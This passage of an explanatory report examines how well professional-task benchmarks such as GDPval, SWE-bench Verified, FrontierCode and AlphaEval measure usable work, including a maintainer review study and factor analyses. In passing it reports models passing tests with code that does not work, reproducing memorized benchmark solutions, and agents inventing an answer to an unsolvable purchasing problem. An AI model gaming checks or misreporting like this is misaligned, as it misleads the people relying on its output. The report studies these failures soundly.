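Some researchers are trying to fill these gaps. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes GDPWorks, a set of 83 tasks from the data company Snorkel AI that adds 36 occupations to GDPval's 44. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) built a method that can generate test questions for all 1,016 occupations in the full O*NET list. A language model plays a worker who explains in an interview where AI could save time, and the questions come from those interviews. They estimate that their questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, against more than $500,000 for GDPval's. But they concede that GDPval's tasks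 are better, because GDPval asks for finished work while their questions test a chatbot's replies.

### What the tasks leave out of a job

Brand and Burnham compared GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents with ordinary office work. People at work usually find out what is wanted by asking the client or manager, but the model can't do this in any of the three benchmarks, or in the price-quote task. The Remote Labor Index's AI critic sends work back, but it presumably has no information about the client's wishes beyond what is in the brief.

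The three benchmarks also don't test whether a model can keep a firm's policies, procedures and goals in mind, as a real employee must. Their designers removed confidential and personal information, which probably simplified the data too. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply exactly what the model needs for each task. Brand and Burnham consider this less of a fault in the Remote Labor Index, because freelancers often get a self-contained brief.

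Some tasks become easier as they age. About 5 percent of GDPval's public tasks are set at a date that has since passed. One requires an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

Each simplification narrows what a good score can show. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, point out that if the benchmark supplies the right sources, a high score is weak evidence that the model could have found them. If it also prescribes the format, the score doesn't show whether the model could have worked out what kind of document was needed. In one GDPval task, the model designs a tool for assessing the risk of applicants for US federal grants, and the task ends when it submits the tool. In a real agency, staff would then use the tool to review applicants, record who approved what and keep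 the records for an audit. Hua and colleagues consider this limit fair as long as nobody reads the score as a measure of grant management.

O*NET lists 22 tasks for lawyers, and the table shows nine of them as an example of how much of one occupation a benchmark could test. Mercor gives the first six as examples, and the last three are from O*NET OnLine's *Job Duties Custom List 23-1011.00 — Lawyers*. The right-hand column is a judgment about whether a benchmark could test the task by giving a model files and grading a written deliverable.

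| Lawyer's task (shortened) | Testable from files? |
|---|---|
| Draft and review legal documents | Yes |
| Interpret laws and rulings for clients | Yes |
| Analyse the probable outcomes of cases | Yes |
| Advise clients on transactions, liability and lawsuits | In part |
| Present evidence in court | No |
| Supervise legal assistants | No |
| Study statutes and decisions that bear on a case | Yes |
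| Search legal records to write opinions | Yes |
| Confer with specialist colleagues | No |

A benchmark could test five of the nine tasks and part of a sixth, since a model can write a letter of advice but can't notice that the client looks worried about something else. The share for all 22 tasks is probably lower, because the rest include writing briefs, which is testable, but also choosing jurors, questioning witnesses and negotiating agreements.

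However, the share of tasks that can be tested may differ from the share of working time they take up. O*NET puts all lawyers in one occupation, including corporate lawyers who draft contracts all day and may never go to court. Testable tasks could fill most of a corporate lawyer's week, while a trial lawyer may spend much less time on them. A law firm can't tell from a single "lawyer" score which kind of lawyer it describes.

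The same problem affects published scores for other jobs. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports that leading models average 0.84 out of 1 on the financial analyst tasks in *BusinessCaseBench*, a benchmark drawn from business cases, but that those tasks cover only 7 of the 14 types of work activity relevant to the job. The score is therefore no evidence of how well the models would do the other seven.

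### Messier files and problems nobody mentioned

Several benchmarks try to restore some of the missing difficulty. The simulated offices in APEX-Agents contain duplicate files, half-finished projects and material about other clients. In one task, the model has to decide whether data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European privacy law, and the folders also hold privacy laws from outside Europe and files on an unrelated client. Brand and Burnham can't tell how realistic the clutter is, since people created it for the benchmark. The model also still can't ask the people who wrote the emails what they meant.

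The tasks in *JobBench*, released in May 2026, are hard mainly because the evidence conflicts. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) also chose its tasks differently, starting from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they would like AI to take over each duty of their own occupation. They kept occupations with an average rating above 3 out of 5, gave priority to those with the largest total pay, and dropped duties that could not be done digitally or graded. The result was 130 tasks in 35 occupations.

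The tasks for reporters illustrate the difference. In the GDPval task that Li and colleagues use for comparison, the model writes an article from a packet of sources that someone else has gathered. But reporters most want to hand over checking facts against sources, so the JobBench task gives the model several years of water-quality data, government guidance and health surveillance records. The model has to work out where contamination exceeded the legal thresholds and which communities are at high risk, and then prepare material for the editors.

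Claude Opus 4.7 had the best result, at 45.9 percent. Scores were 26 to 31 points higher on JobBench's easier set of tasks, which come from the same occupations but have fewer conflicts between sources and don't require searching the web. The gap roughly indicates how much models benefit from cleaner sources, but these explain only part of it, because the easier tasks also require less reasoning and fewer documents.

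Tasks chosen because workers want them automated aren't a representative sample of work. They leave out the things people like doing or don't trust a machine with, which may be the most valuable parts of the job. The designers also ran several agents on each candidate task and kept it only if the agents together satisfied more than 90 percent of the rubric. This removes faulty rubrics, but also work that no current agent can do. In APEX-Agents, experts did nearly the opposite and adjusted their tasks to be hard for particular models. Both practices move the scores away from what a random sample of the work would give.

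JobBench still tells the model what to look for. In practice, clients often don't know what their problem is. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), released in October by a company that supplies data to AI developers, tests this in tax work. It has 50 assignments and 1,789 files, with a median of 30 files per assignment. In one assignment, a client named Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether it would be better for taxes to sell in October 2026 or January 2027. US homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of the gain if they lived in the property for at least two of the five years before the sale. Both of Anna's dates qualify. But if the sale slips past August 2027, she no longer meets the condition and could owe a great deal of tax. She didn't ask about this, but a good adviser would tell her. OpenAI's Astra failed to identify the deadline in all five attempts, while Anthropic's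 Opus identified it in all five.

In another assignment, a company that services silos believes it operates only in Alabama, but its dispatch log shows crews working in five states, so it may owe taxes in the other four. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8 percent of attempts. Passing requires a score of 95 percent on the rubric, so a failed attempt may still contain much useful work.

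Of these benchmarks, DAYJOB comes closest to testing professional judgment. But its designers had to know about each hidden problem to grade it, and they put the evidence in the files. A model could learn that there is always something to find. Most real clients' files probably contain no hidden problem, and an adviser who raises five imaginary problems for every real one wastes time. To test whether a model raises false alarms, a benchmark would need many assignments in which nothing is wrong, and a penalty for each one.

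### When a narrow sample can still rank models

Defenders of these benchmarks reasonably reply that a firm already set on buying an AI model only needs to know which one is better, and a small, tidy sample of work may be enough for that. Driving tests leave out most of what happens on the road, yet people who pass easily are probably better drivers than people who fail badly. This argument holds if the models that do best on the tested work also tend to do best on the rest.

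Wan and colleagues tested this with ten models. They chose 20 work activities that appear often in public chatbot conversations and 20 that don't, and generated questions for all 40. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both groups, with an average Spearman correlation (the correlation between ranks rather than scores) of 0.86.

But the same method produced the questions for both groups, and a language model graded all the answers. When Wan and colleagues compared their generated questions with real users' questions about the same 20 activities, the correlation fell to 0.67. Changing the type of question changed the ranking more than changing the type of work did, which suggests that the tasks' artificial form is a bigger problem for rankings than their narrow range of occupations.

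*ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026), a quiz of 480 questions on professional rules and standards in 116 occupations, gives similar support. Its ranking of models had a correlation of 0.90 with GDPval's, but only five models appeared in both, so this means that one neighbouring pair swapped places. Weighting the occupations by total pay left the top three models in the same order. Results for individual occupations were much less stable. GPT-5.4 answered 60 percent of the questions correctly overall but none of those for actuaries. Most occupations have only a handful of questions, so this may be bad luck, but an insurance company should still test a model on its own work before relying on the overall ranking.

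Rankings are least dependable when the models are close together. Mercor has published scores for five models on GDPval's public tasks and on its own extension of the benchmark:

| Model | Public GDPval | Mercor's extension |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |

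Fable 5 goes from last on the public set to first on the other, and the rank correlation between the two sets is −0.2. Four of the five public scores are within 1.5 points of each other, so their order could easily be chance. Fable 5's rise is harder to explain by chance, but the other models may have learned more from the public tasks. The newer Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 come first and second on both sets, and including them raises the correlation to 0.57. Testing a wide range of models can make a benchmark's ranking look reliable even when it can't separate the few that a buyer is choosing between.

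Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out what makes a ranking more dependable. They define reliability as

*V* / (*V* + *E*),

where *V* is the variation between models that persists across tasks, benchmarks and scaffolds, and *E* is the variation that can change their order by accident. In simplified form,

*E* = *B*/*b* + *S*/*s* + *T*/*n*.

Here *B*, *S* and *T* measure how much the models' relative performance depends on the benchmark, the scaffold and the task, and *b*, *s* and *n* are the numbers of benchmarks, scaffolds and tasks. Adding more tasks of the same kind shrinks only the last term. In their data, even an unlimited number of such tasks would raise a benchmark's reliability by at most 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine different benchmarks would raise it from 0.44 to 0.75.

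These figures come from benchmarks for programming, web browsing, customer service and similar work, so they may not hold exactly for GDPval or APEX-Agents, but the reasoning applies to any benchmark. If OpenAI wanted GDPval to rank models more reliably, adding a few hundred tasks with cluttered folders, or with a client who answers questions, would probably help more than adding another thousand tidy requests. Rankings can also depend on the scaffold. Hardy and colleagues found that changing the scaffold could largely reorder the models on one web-browsing benchmark, while the order mostly held on a benchmark about reproducing scientific results. A firm should therefore look for a ranking that tested models in the software it intends to buy.

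The reply also fails when the test and the work have too little in common. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared older language models' rankings on tests of common sense with their rankings on the practical tasks those tests are supposed to inform. On average, a model's rank differed by six or seven places between the two. Professional-task benchmarks are much closer to the work they represent, so their rankings should match performance at work more closely, particularly for jobs that mainly produce documents. There is less reason to expect this for jobs that consist largely of dealing with people, since few benchmarks test that.

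As with hiring tests, even a correct ranking doesn't show how well a model performs. GPT-5.4 beats GPT-5.3-Codex on both GDPval and JobBench, but it scores 83.0 percent on GDPval and 38.9 percent on JobBench's harder set, partly because the scoring rules differ. A firm that wanted to know how many of its reporters' or sales staff's tasks it could hand over to AI would get very different answers depending on which benchmark it used.

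## Would an employer accept work that passes?

One way to find out how much work a firm could hand over is to show AI output that passed a test to the people who would normally decide whether to use it. Software is convenient for this because open-source projects publish their code, and their maintainers routinely accept or reject changes that outsiders propose. The best-known coding benchmark also consists of old problems from these projects.

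That benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from 12 software projects written in Python. The model receives a bug report or feature request, along with the project's code from before a person resolved it. The model writes a change without seeing the tests. A program then runs two sets of tests, and the change must pass them all. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is resolved, and the other checks that everything else still works.

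### Four maintainers and 296 AI changes

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a study of how often maintainers would merge such changes (adopt them into the project). It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 changes written by GPT-5 and four Claude models for 95 of the 500 problems. Of these changes, 265 had passed the automated tests, and the 31 that had failed were included as a side check.

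For each change, the maintainers said whether they would accept it or ask for revisions, and gave their main reason. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each one, though they might have guessed from the style.

METR also mixed in 47 of the original human changes, which the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these, so even work that was good enough in real life had about a one in three chance of rejection. To allow for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by that of the human changes:

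adjusted rate = share accepted / 0.68.

If maintainers accept 34 percent of a model's changes and 68 percent of the human changes, the model's adjusted rate is 0.34 / 0.68, or 50 percent.

The adjusted rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, and the unadjusted rates averaged 34.9 points below. These gaps imply that about 57 percent of the AI attempts passed the tests and about 22 percent satisfied a maintainer. The maintainers therefore accepted just under 40 percent of the AI changes that had passed, compared with 68 percent of the human ones.

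The adjustment makes sense if maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI change as a good human one. But with only 47 changes in the sample, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 percent. The adjusted gap would then be between about 16 and 29 points, which is still large. A firm whose own reviewers are this strict would see the unadjusted rate.

Some rejections were for code quality, such as wordy code or a style that broke the project's conventions. Others were for changes that passed the tests but broke something else in the project or didn't solve the problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed without working. Claude Opus 4 improved mostly by writing working but poor-quality code where earlier models had failed the tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5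 improved the code quality.

METR also tried a looser standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80 percent of the way to being acceptable. About 85 percent of the human changes met this standard. The models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores, so fussiness about final details doesn't explain the gap.

The maintainers' decisions also changed how the models compared. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems and Sonnet 4.5 on 63, so a buyer would have thought them equal. METR converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5's horizon was 39 minutes by the automated tests but 2 minutes by the maintainers' decisions, while Sonnet 4.5's fell from 50 minutes to 8. These estimates are rough because SWE-bench has few very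 short or very long tasks, but GPT-5's code quality was clearly weaker.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. They had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises, and METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the faults. The maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, but METR made things easier for the AI by telling them to overlook missing tests. The study used one benchmark and one scaffold, and its newest model dates from September 2025.

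The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance did, with a standard error of 5.5. For only the models that set records, the difference is 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and on the scikit-learn problems acceptance rose faster than test scores.

Joel Becker, who worked on the study, expects such gaps to matter less and less. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Becker argues that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap closes quickly. At that pace, going from 8 minutes to 50 would take 8 to 16 months. That is a good reason not to apply METR's acceptance rates to the models of late 2026. But newer models also score higher on the tests, so their scores could still overstate how much of their work a maintainer would accept.

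### Tests that reject correct work

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers filter an older benchmark. In February 2026, the company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4 percent of the problems had serious flaws.

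The most common flaw, in 35.5 percent of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. One request is for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the request, so a working solution with a different name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. For example, one human-written change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues. The benchmark's request describes only one, but the tests cover all three.

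About 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, are flawed. If a model could pass none of them honestly, its highest honest score would be about 84 percent. The best models had already reached 80.9 percent, so bad tests probably caused many of their remaining failures.

Models can pass a flawed test if they have memorized the answer, though. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One problem's tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the request doesn't specify, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release history in its written reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of the requests or solutions from memory. Overly strict tests therefore lower the score of a model that works the problem out more than the score of one that has memorized the solution.

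These findings seem to conflict with METR's side check, in which maintainers reviewed AI changes that had failed the tests. The tests had wrongly rejected acceptable work on only one of the 27 problems covered. But a change that fails an unfair test, for example because of a function name, may also have other faults. The check was also small, and METR did not choose the changes at random. The true share of problems where tests reject acceptable work could be as high as 19 percent, which would shrink METR's 24-point gap to about 12 points. Overly strict tests could therefore offset part of the leniency that METR found, but probably not all of it.

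OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracts that advice after a second audit, which estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. AI agents with human supervision identified 200 broken tasks out of 731, and human engineers identified 249. Some tasks had overly strict tests, and others had tests so thin that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers judged thin tests to be the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, more than twice the agents' figure.

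The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If only 70 percent of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of the 80.3 must come from broken tasks, which models passed through weak tests, lucky guesses or memorized solutions. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its audit results and a second score on the cleaner tasks. The second score would let buyers see how much of the rise is real.

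### Grading code as a maintainer would

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, designed its FrontierCode benchmark around METR's question of whether a maintainer would merge the change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. The maintainers also listed what they would look for in a review. Some of these criteria are blockers, which a change must meet before they would merge it. Others concern readability and style. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and otherwise it earns a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

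FrontierCode uses ordinary tests to check whether the change works. It also runs the model's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there can't detect the fault. It checks whether the model changed files it had no reason to touch, and an AI judge reviews the style. A language model adapts the tests to the names each solution uses, so that a good solution isn't rejected over a function name. The maintainers then try to get a deliberately bad solution past their own grading, and to find out whether it wrongly rejects a good but unusual one.

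In one task, the model has to route all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The user would see the same text, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line of a long warning would go to the new place. The maintainer had said that a change with this flaw could not be merged. It would still have passed a SWE-bench test that only compared the output.

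Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43 percent more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which covers requirements that a competent programmer would infer. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in neighbouring code, the model should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5 percent. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

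The stricter version separates the models more. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 are 17 points apart on it, up from 7 on the previous version. Some of the increase could come from the larger tasks, but it fits METR's finding that models with similar test results can differ in how acceptable their work is.

A score of 45.5 percent doesn't mean maintainers would merge 45.5 percent of the changes, partly because the score gives different weights to different criteria. FrontierCode may also be stricter than real code review. In 80 percent of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, in part because Cognition's audits found faults in the originals. Some of those human changes would presumably fail the benchmark. METR's maintainers rejected a third of the human work they saw. Without a similar baseline for FrontierCode, it is hard to tell how far a model scoring 45.5 percent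 is from a good human contributor.

### Requirements from companies with paying customers

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to other kinds of work. It uses 94 tasks from seven companies that use AI agents in their business. The researchers spent about a month with each company finding out what it needed. The companies' first requests were often far from the real task. One company that handles clinical trial data asked for Word documents to be converted into a structured file format. In meetings, the researchers learned that the agent would also have to identify the phases of a trial, extract the rules that trigger each visit, match them to the fields of a form and check them for conflicts.

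Where possible, the companies' own decisions serve as the answer key. In one task, the agent reads 24 internship applications and picks six people to interview. Its score depends on how closely its list matches the company's. If the company also chose six, picking at random would score 25 out of 100 on average. The best agent averaged 38.9 on the personnel tasks, which isn't far above guessing if the other tasks are similar. But two recruiters at the same company might not agree much either. Scoring a second recruiter's list would show how high a score is realistic.

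Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code scored highest overall, with 64.4 out of 100. The same model scored 53.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. These are averages of partial scores, so they don't show how many of the 94 deliverables a company would have accepted. Lu and colleagues also convert the scores into money and estimate that the best agent's work was worth $110,000 to $165,000. They assume that a deliverable with 64 percent of the marks is worth 64 percent of the price, but a customer who can't use the file would pay nothing for it.

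Some of the failures would worry an employer more than a low average score. Some investment reports gave a market's size as $50 billion in one section and $80 billion two pages later. When a purchasing problem had no solution because its requirements conflicted, most agents invented one instead of saying that none existed, and a buyer might place an order based on it.

Several of the companies raised their standards during the project as the agents got better. METR notes that open-source maintainers' standards may also shift as AI writes and reviews more of the code. Acceptance depends on what else is available, so work that meets the standard in 2026 could be rejected in 2027.

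### How far graders agree on office work

Most office work can't be tested the way code can, so benchmarks rely on human graders or on an AI judge that imitates them. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues score a grader's verdict as 1 if the AI deliverable wins, 0.5 if it ties and 0 if it loses. Two graders' agreement on a deliverable is one minus the difference between their scores. Agreement averaged 71 percent between human graders and 66 percent between the AI judge and humans.

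The five-point difference between people and the AI judge is larger than it looks, because two graders who tossed coins would agree 50 percent of the time. People are 21 points above that and the AI judge is 16. The AI judge did worst on strong OpenAI models. It is based on GPT-5, and AI judges are known to favour output like their own. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 public tasks, for reasons such as having no internet access.

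In *AlphaEval*, two experts agreed on 84.7 percent of verdicts, and the AI judge agreed with one expert 85.0 percent of the time and with the other 89.7 percent. The graders decided whether a deliverable met one specific point, which is easier than choosing the better of two whole files. The higher agreement doesn't show that these verdicts are closer to what a client would decide.

Random disagreement between graders mostly averages out over GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per model, so it has little effect on the overall win-or-tie rate. But an employer judges one file at a time, so the grader's taste matters a great deal.

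An employer also needs to know how much of the AI's work is usable, including the files that lost to a professional's. When experts rated how bad GPT-5's losing files were, 23 percent of their ratings put the AI version ahead after all, roughly 48 percent called it acceptable but weaker, and the other 29 percent called it "bad" or "catastrophic". About 61 percent of GPT-5's files lost. If none of the winning files were that bad, around 18 percent of everything GPT-5 produced was bad or catastrophic, including just under 2 percent that was catastrophic.

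By this count, about 82 percent of GPT-5's deliverables were usable, about twice its win rate of 39 percent. GDPval's headline figure may therefore understate how much work an employer could use, whereas SWE-bench Verified overstated it. But the experts who judged the deliverables didn't have to pay for them or put their name to them. On the Remote Labor Index, where evaluators ask whether a reasonable client would accept the deliverable, GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7 percent of projects. Those projects are longer and more visual, which explains some of the difference, but "could be used" is also a much lower standard than "a client would accept this".

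### What an average score can hide

GDPval's estimates of time and money saved leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can matter a lot. Suppose a medical equipment manufacturer has two models write 1,000 price quotes each and sends them out unread. Each sound quote from model A saves $110 of staff time, and each one from model B, which writes slightly less well, saves $100. Each quote with a catastrophic mistake, such as a zero missing from the price, costs the firm $20,000.

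| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound quotes | 980, scoring 92 | 999, scoring 85 |
| Ruinous quotes | 20, scoring 0 | 1, scoring 0 |
| Average score | 90.2 | 84.9 |
| Saved on sound quotes | $107,800 | $99,900 |
| Lost on ruinous quotes | $400,000 | $20,000 |
| Net result per quote | −$292 | +$80 |

Model A wins on average quality and would lose the firm nearly $300 per quote. The average treats a ruinous quote as 92 points worse than a good one, but in money it is about 180 times as large as the saving from a good one. In general, if *p* is the chance of a ruinous failure, *L* its cost and *s* the saving when the work is sound, the expected gain per deliverable is

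(1 − *p*) × *s* − *p* × *L*.

With *s* = $100 and *L* = $20,000, the firm breaks even when *p* is about 0.5 percent. Model A's rate of 2 percent is close to GPT-5's estimated rate of catastrophic work on GDPval, though newer models may do better.

Checking the quotes helps. If a reviewer costs $30 per quote and catches 18 of model A's 20 ruinous ones, the firm gains about $38 per quote, less than half of what it gets from model B without review. People also send out quotes with zeros missing, so the model's error rate should be compared with that of the firm's own staff. GDPval doesn't include a human rate for such errors, because its severity ratings covered only GPT-5's work.

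Benchmarks are also too small to detect failures this rare. If a model completes *n* independent tasks without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95 percent confidence level. Even if a model completed all 220 public GDPval tasks without a catastrophe, the rate could still be 1.4 percent, which in this example means an expected loss of more than $170 per quote. Showing that the rate is below the break-even point of 0.5 percent would take about 600 price quotes without a catastrophe, but GDPval has only 30 tasks for each occupation.

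## Do these benchmarks measure something that ordinary AI tests do not?

Adding 600 price quotes to GDPval would be expensive, since experts already need about 2,000 hours to grade one model. A computer can mark a science quiz in minutes. If the quiz ranks models in the same order as GDPval, a buyer who only wants to know which model is best could use the quiz instead.

Professional-task benchmarks may measure much the same thing as ordinary AI tests, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks in its database and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, had a median of 0.68, not far below the 0.79 for pairs from the same category.

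### How factor analysis works

The psychologist Charles Spearman observed the same pattern in people in 1904. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on very different ones, and he proposed a single general intelligence to explain this (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). Factor analysis, which grew out of this work, is a method for finding a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many tests.

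Suppose five models take two exam-style tests and two tests made up of work tasks. The scores here are invented.

| Model | Science quiz | Maths problems | Office tasks | Banking tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29 | 25 | 35 | 31 | 30 |
| B | 45 | 47 | 33 | 35 | 40 |
| C | 48 | 52 | 48 | 52 | 50 |
| D | 53 | 55 | 65 | 67 | 60 |
| E | 75 | 71 | 69 | 65 | 70 |

Each model's four scores are all within seven points of its average, so the average is a good guide to them. Differences between the averages account for 91 percent of the variation in the table, so a single factor, general ability, explains most of it. But B does better on exams than on work tasks, and D does the reverse. A second factor, the difference between exam and work-task performance, accounts for another 8 percent.

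With two factors, the method writes each score as

*z* = *a*₁ × *F*₁ + *a*₂ × *F*₂ + *e*.

Here *z* is the model's score on one test, in standard deviations from the mean, and *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the model's levels on the two factors. The test's loadings, *a*₁ and *a*₂, measure how closely its scores follow each factor. The remainder, *e*, is the part of the score specific to that test, including noise. The variation that tests share is called their common variance.

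To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis, which compares the real table with tables of random numbers of the same size. They keep a factor only if it accounts for more variation than the corresponding factor in nearly all of the random tables. They would drop the second factor in the example because, with only five models, random numbers often produce a pattern that strong.

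A factor can be too weak to pass the statistical rule and still change a buyer's decision. Model E beats D by 19 points on the exams but by only one point on the work tasks, so if D is cheaper, it may be the better purchase.

### Why one factor dominates AI scores

In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in test scores. It is usually stronger in AI models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, using data from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation. An earlier study, described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found about 66 percent.

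These percentages don't show that AI models have a more general intelligence than people do. Krakauer points out that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, so old models are bad at nearly everything and new ones are good. The models also learn from overlapping internet text. Their scores could therefore rise together even if the underlying skills were unrelated.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce almost the same scores. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and raising it improves them at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. For a firm whose work resembles no benchmark, a rising general score would mean that models are getting better at its tasks if the deep world is the real one.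 In the contingent world, models would get better at those tasks only if some developer trained for them.

### Zhu's test of the economic benchmarks

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the most direct study of whether work benchmarks measure anything that ordinary AI tests do not. Zhu copied the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and kept 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting for how much it reasons, so the same model can appear more than once. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

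Zhu counted four benchmarks as economic: GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. In Terminal-Bench, a model carries out tasks by typing commands to a computer. In the last two, it serves a simulated customer while following a company's policies. The other eight benchmarks cover areas such as science knowledge, physics problems, long documents and following instructions. Zhu left out APEX-Agents because only 26 configurations had a score on it.

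Zhu set four hypotheses and their pass marks before looking at the data. The first was that one factor would dominate, and one did, accounting for 74.5 percent of the common variance. (Zhu extracted three factors to calculate this share, since a single factor would account for 100 percent by definition.) A model's release date accounts for about half of the variation in the dominant factor.

Zhu then removed the trend over time from every benchmark and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6 percent. This was just short of the 15-point drop Zhu had required, and Zhu reported it as a miss. The margin of error runs from a rise of 5 points to a drop of 33, so it is unclear from these data how much of the general factor comes from newer models being better.

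The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. The first factor accounts for 9.53 of the 12 units of variance (one per benchmark), and the second accounts for only 0.91. Because the second factor reaches 1.57 in random tables of the same size, parallel analysis keeps only the first, both before and after adjusting for release date.

When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. But two benchmarks outside the economic group also loaded highly on it, a harder set of Terminal-Bench tasks (0.82) and a knowledge quiz that penalises made-up answers (0.69), so the factor is hard to read as skill at paid work. It may have more to do with carrying out long tasks reliably, paid or not.

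To test the last hypothesis, Zhu hid the scores from one economic benchmark at a time and tried to predict them from the other eleven benchmarks. The percentages show how much of the variation in the hidden scores each method accounted for, averaged over the four economic benchmarks.

| Information used | Variance accounted for |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model size | 46% |
| Plain average of the other benchmarks | 77% |
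| Three factors | 81% |
| Three factors plus facts about the model | 80% |

A plain average therefore predicts almost as well as several factors. Using several factors reduced the typical error from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations, a small improvement whose margin of error excludes zero. Oddly, the first factor on its own accounted for only 11 percent, far less than the plain average. This may be because, as Zhu notes, the software could not determine the factor's direction well, which is also a reason not to read too much into individual factors.

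The gain from using several factors appears with linear methods, which multiply each predictor by a weight and add the results. With tree-based methods, which sort models into groups by a series of cut-offs, the three factors predict all four economic benchmarks worse than the average does. Zhu relies more on the linear results because those methods had smaller errors, and 96 cases is not many for a tree-based method. This is reasonable, but the plan had not specified which method would count.

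The gain also isn't specific to economic benchmarks, since using several factors improved the predictions for the other eight slightly more. The scores have some structure that a plain average misses, but it isn't particularly related to work.

The 77 percent figure doesn't show that exam-style tests alone can predict scores on work tasks. When Zhu hid GDPval, the other three economic benchmarks stayed among the predictors, and when Zhu hid Terminal-Bench v2.1, the harder Terminal-Bench set stayed in. Testing whether exam-style tests are enough would require hiding all four economic benchmarks together. Nobody has done this, though the figure might not fall by much, because the economic benchmarks correlate with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other.

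Published "general" scores have the same problem. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GDPval 20 percent of the weight in its Intelligence Index, Terminal-Bench 16 percent and τ³-Banking 14 percent. Three of Zhu's economic benchmarks therefore made up half of this general score. Using the index to predict GDPval scores partly compares GDPval with itself.

### How much the grading matters

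The GDPval scores in Zhu's data come from Artificial Analysis, not from OpenAI's human experts. Brand and Burnham explain that Artificial Analysis runs the public tasks and has an AI judge compare the models' deliverables with each other, but includes no human deliverables. Zhu's results may therefore not hold for the version that human experts grade.

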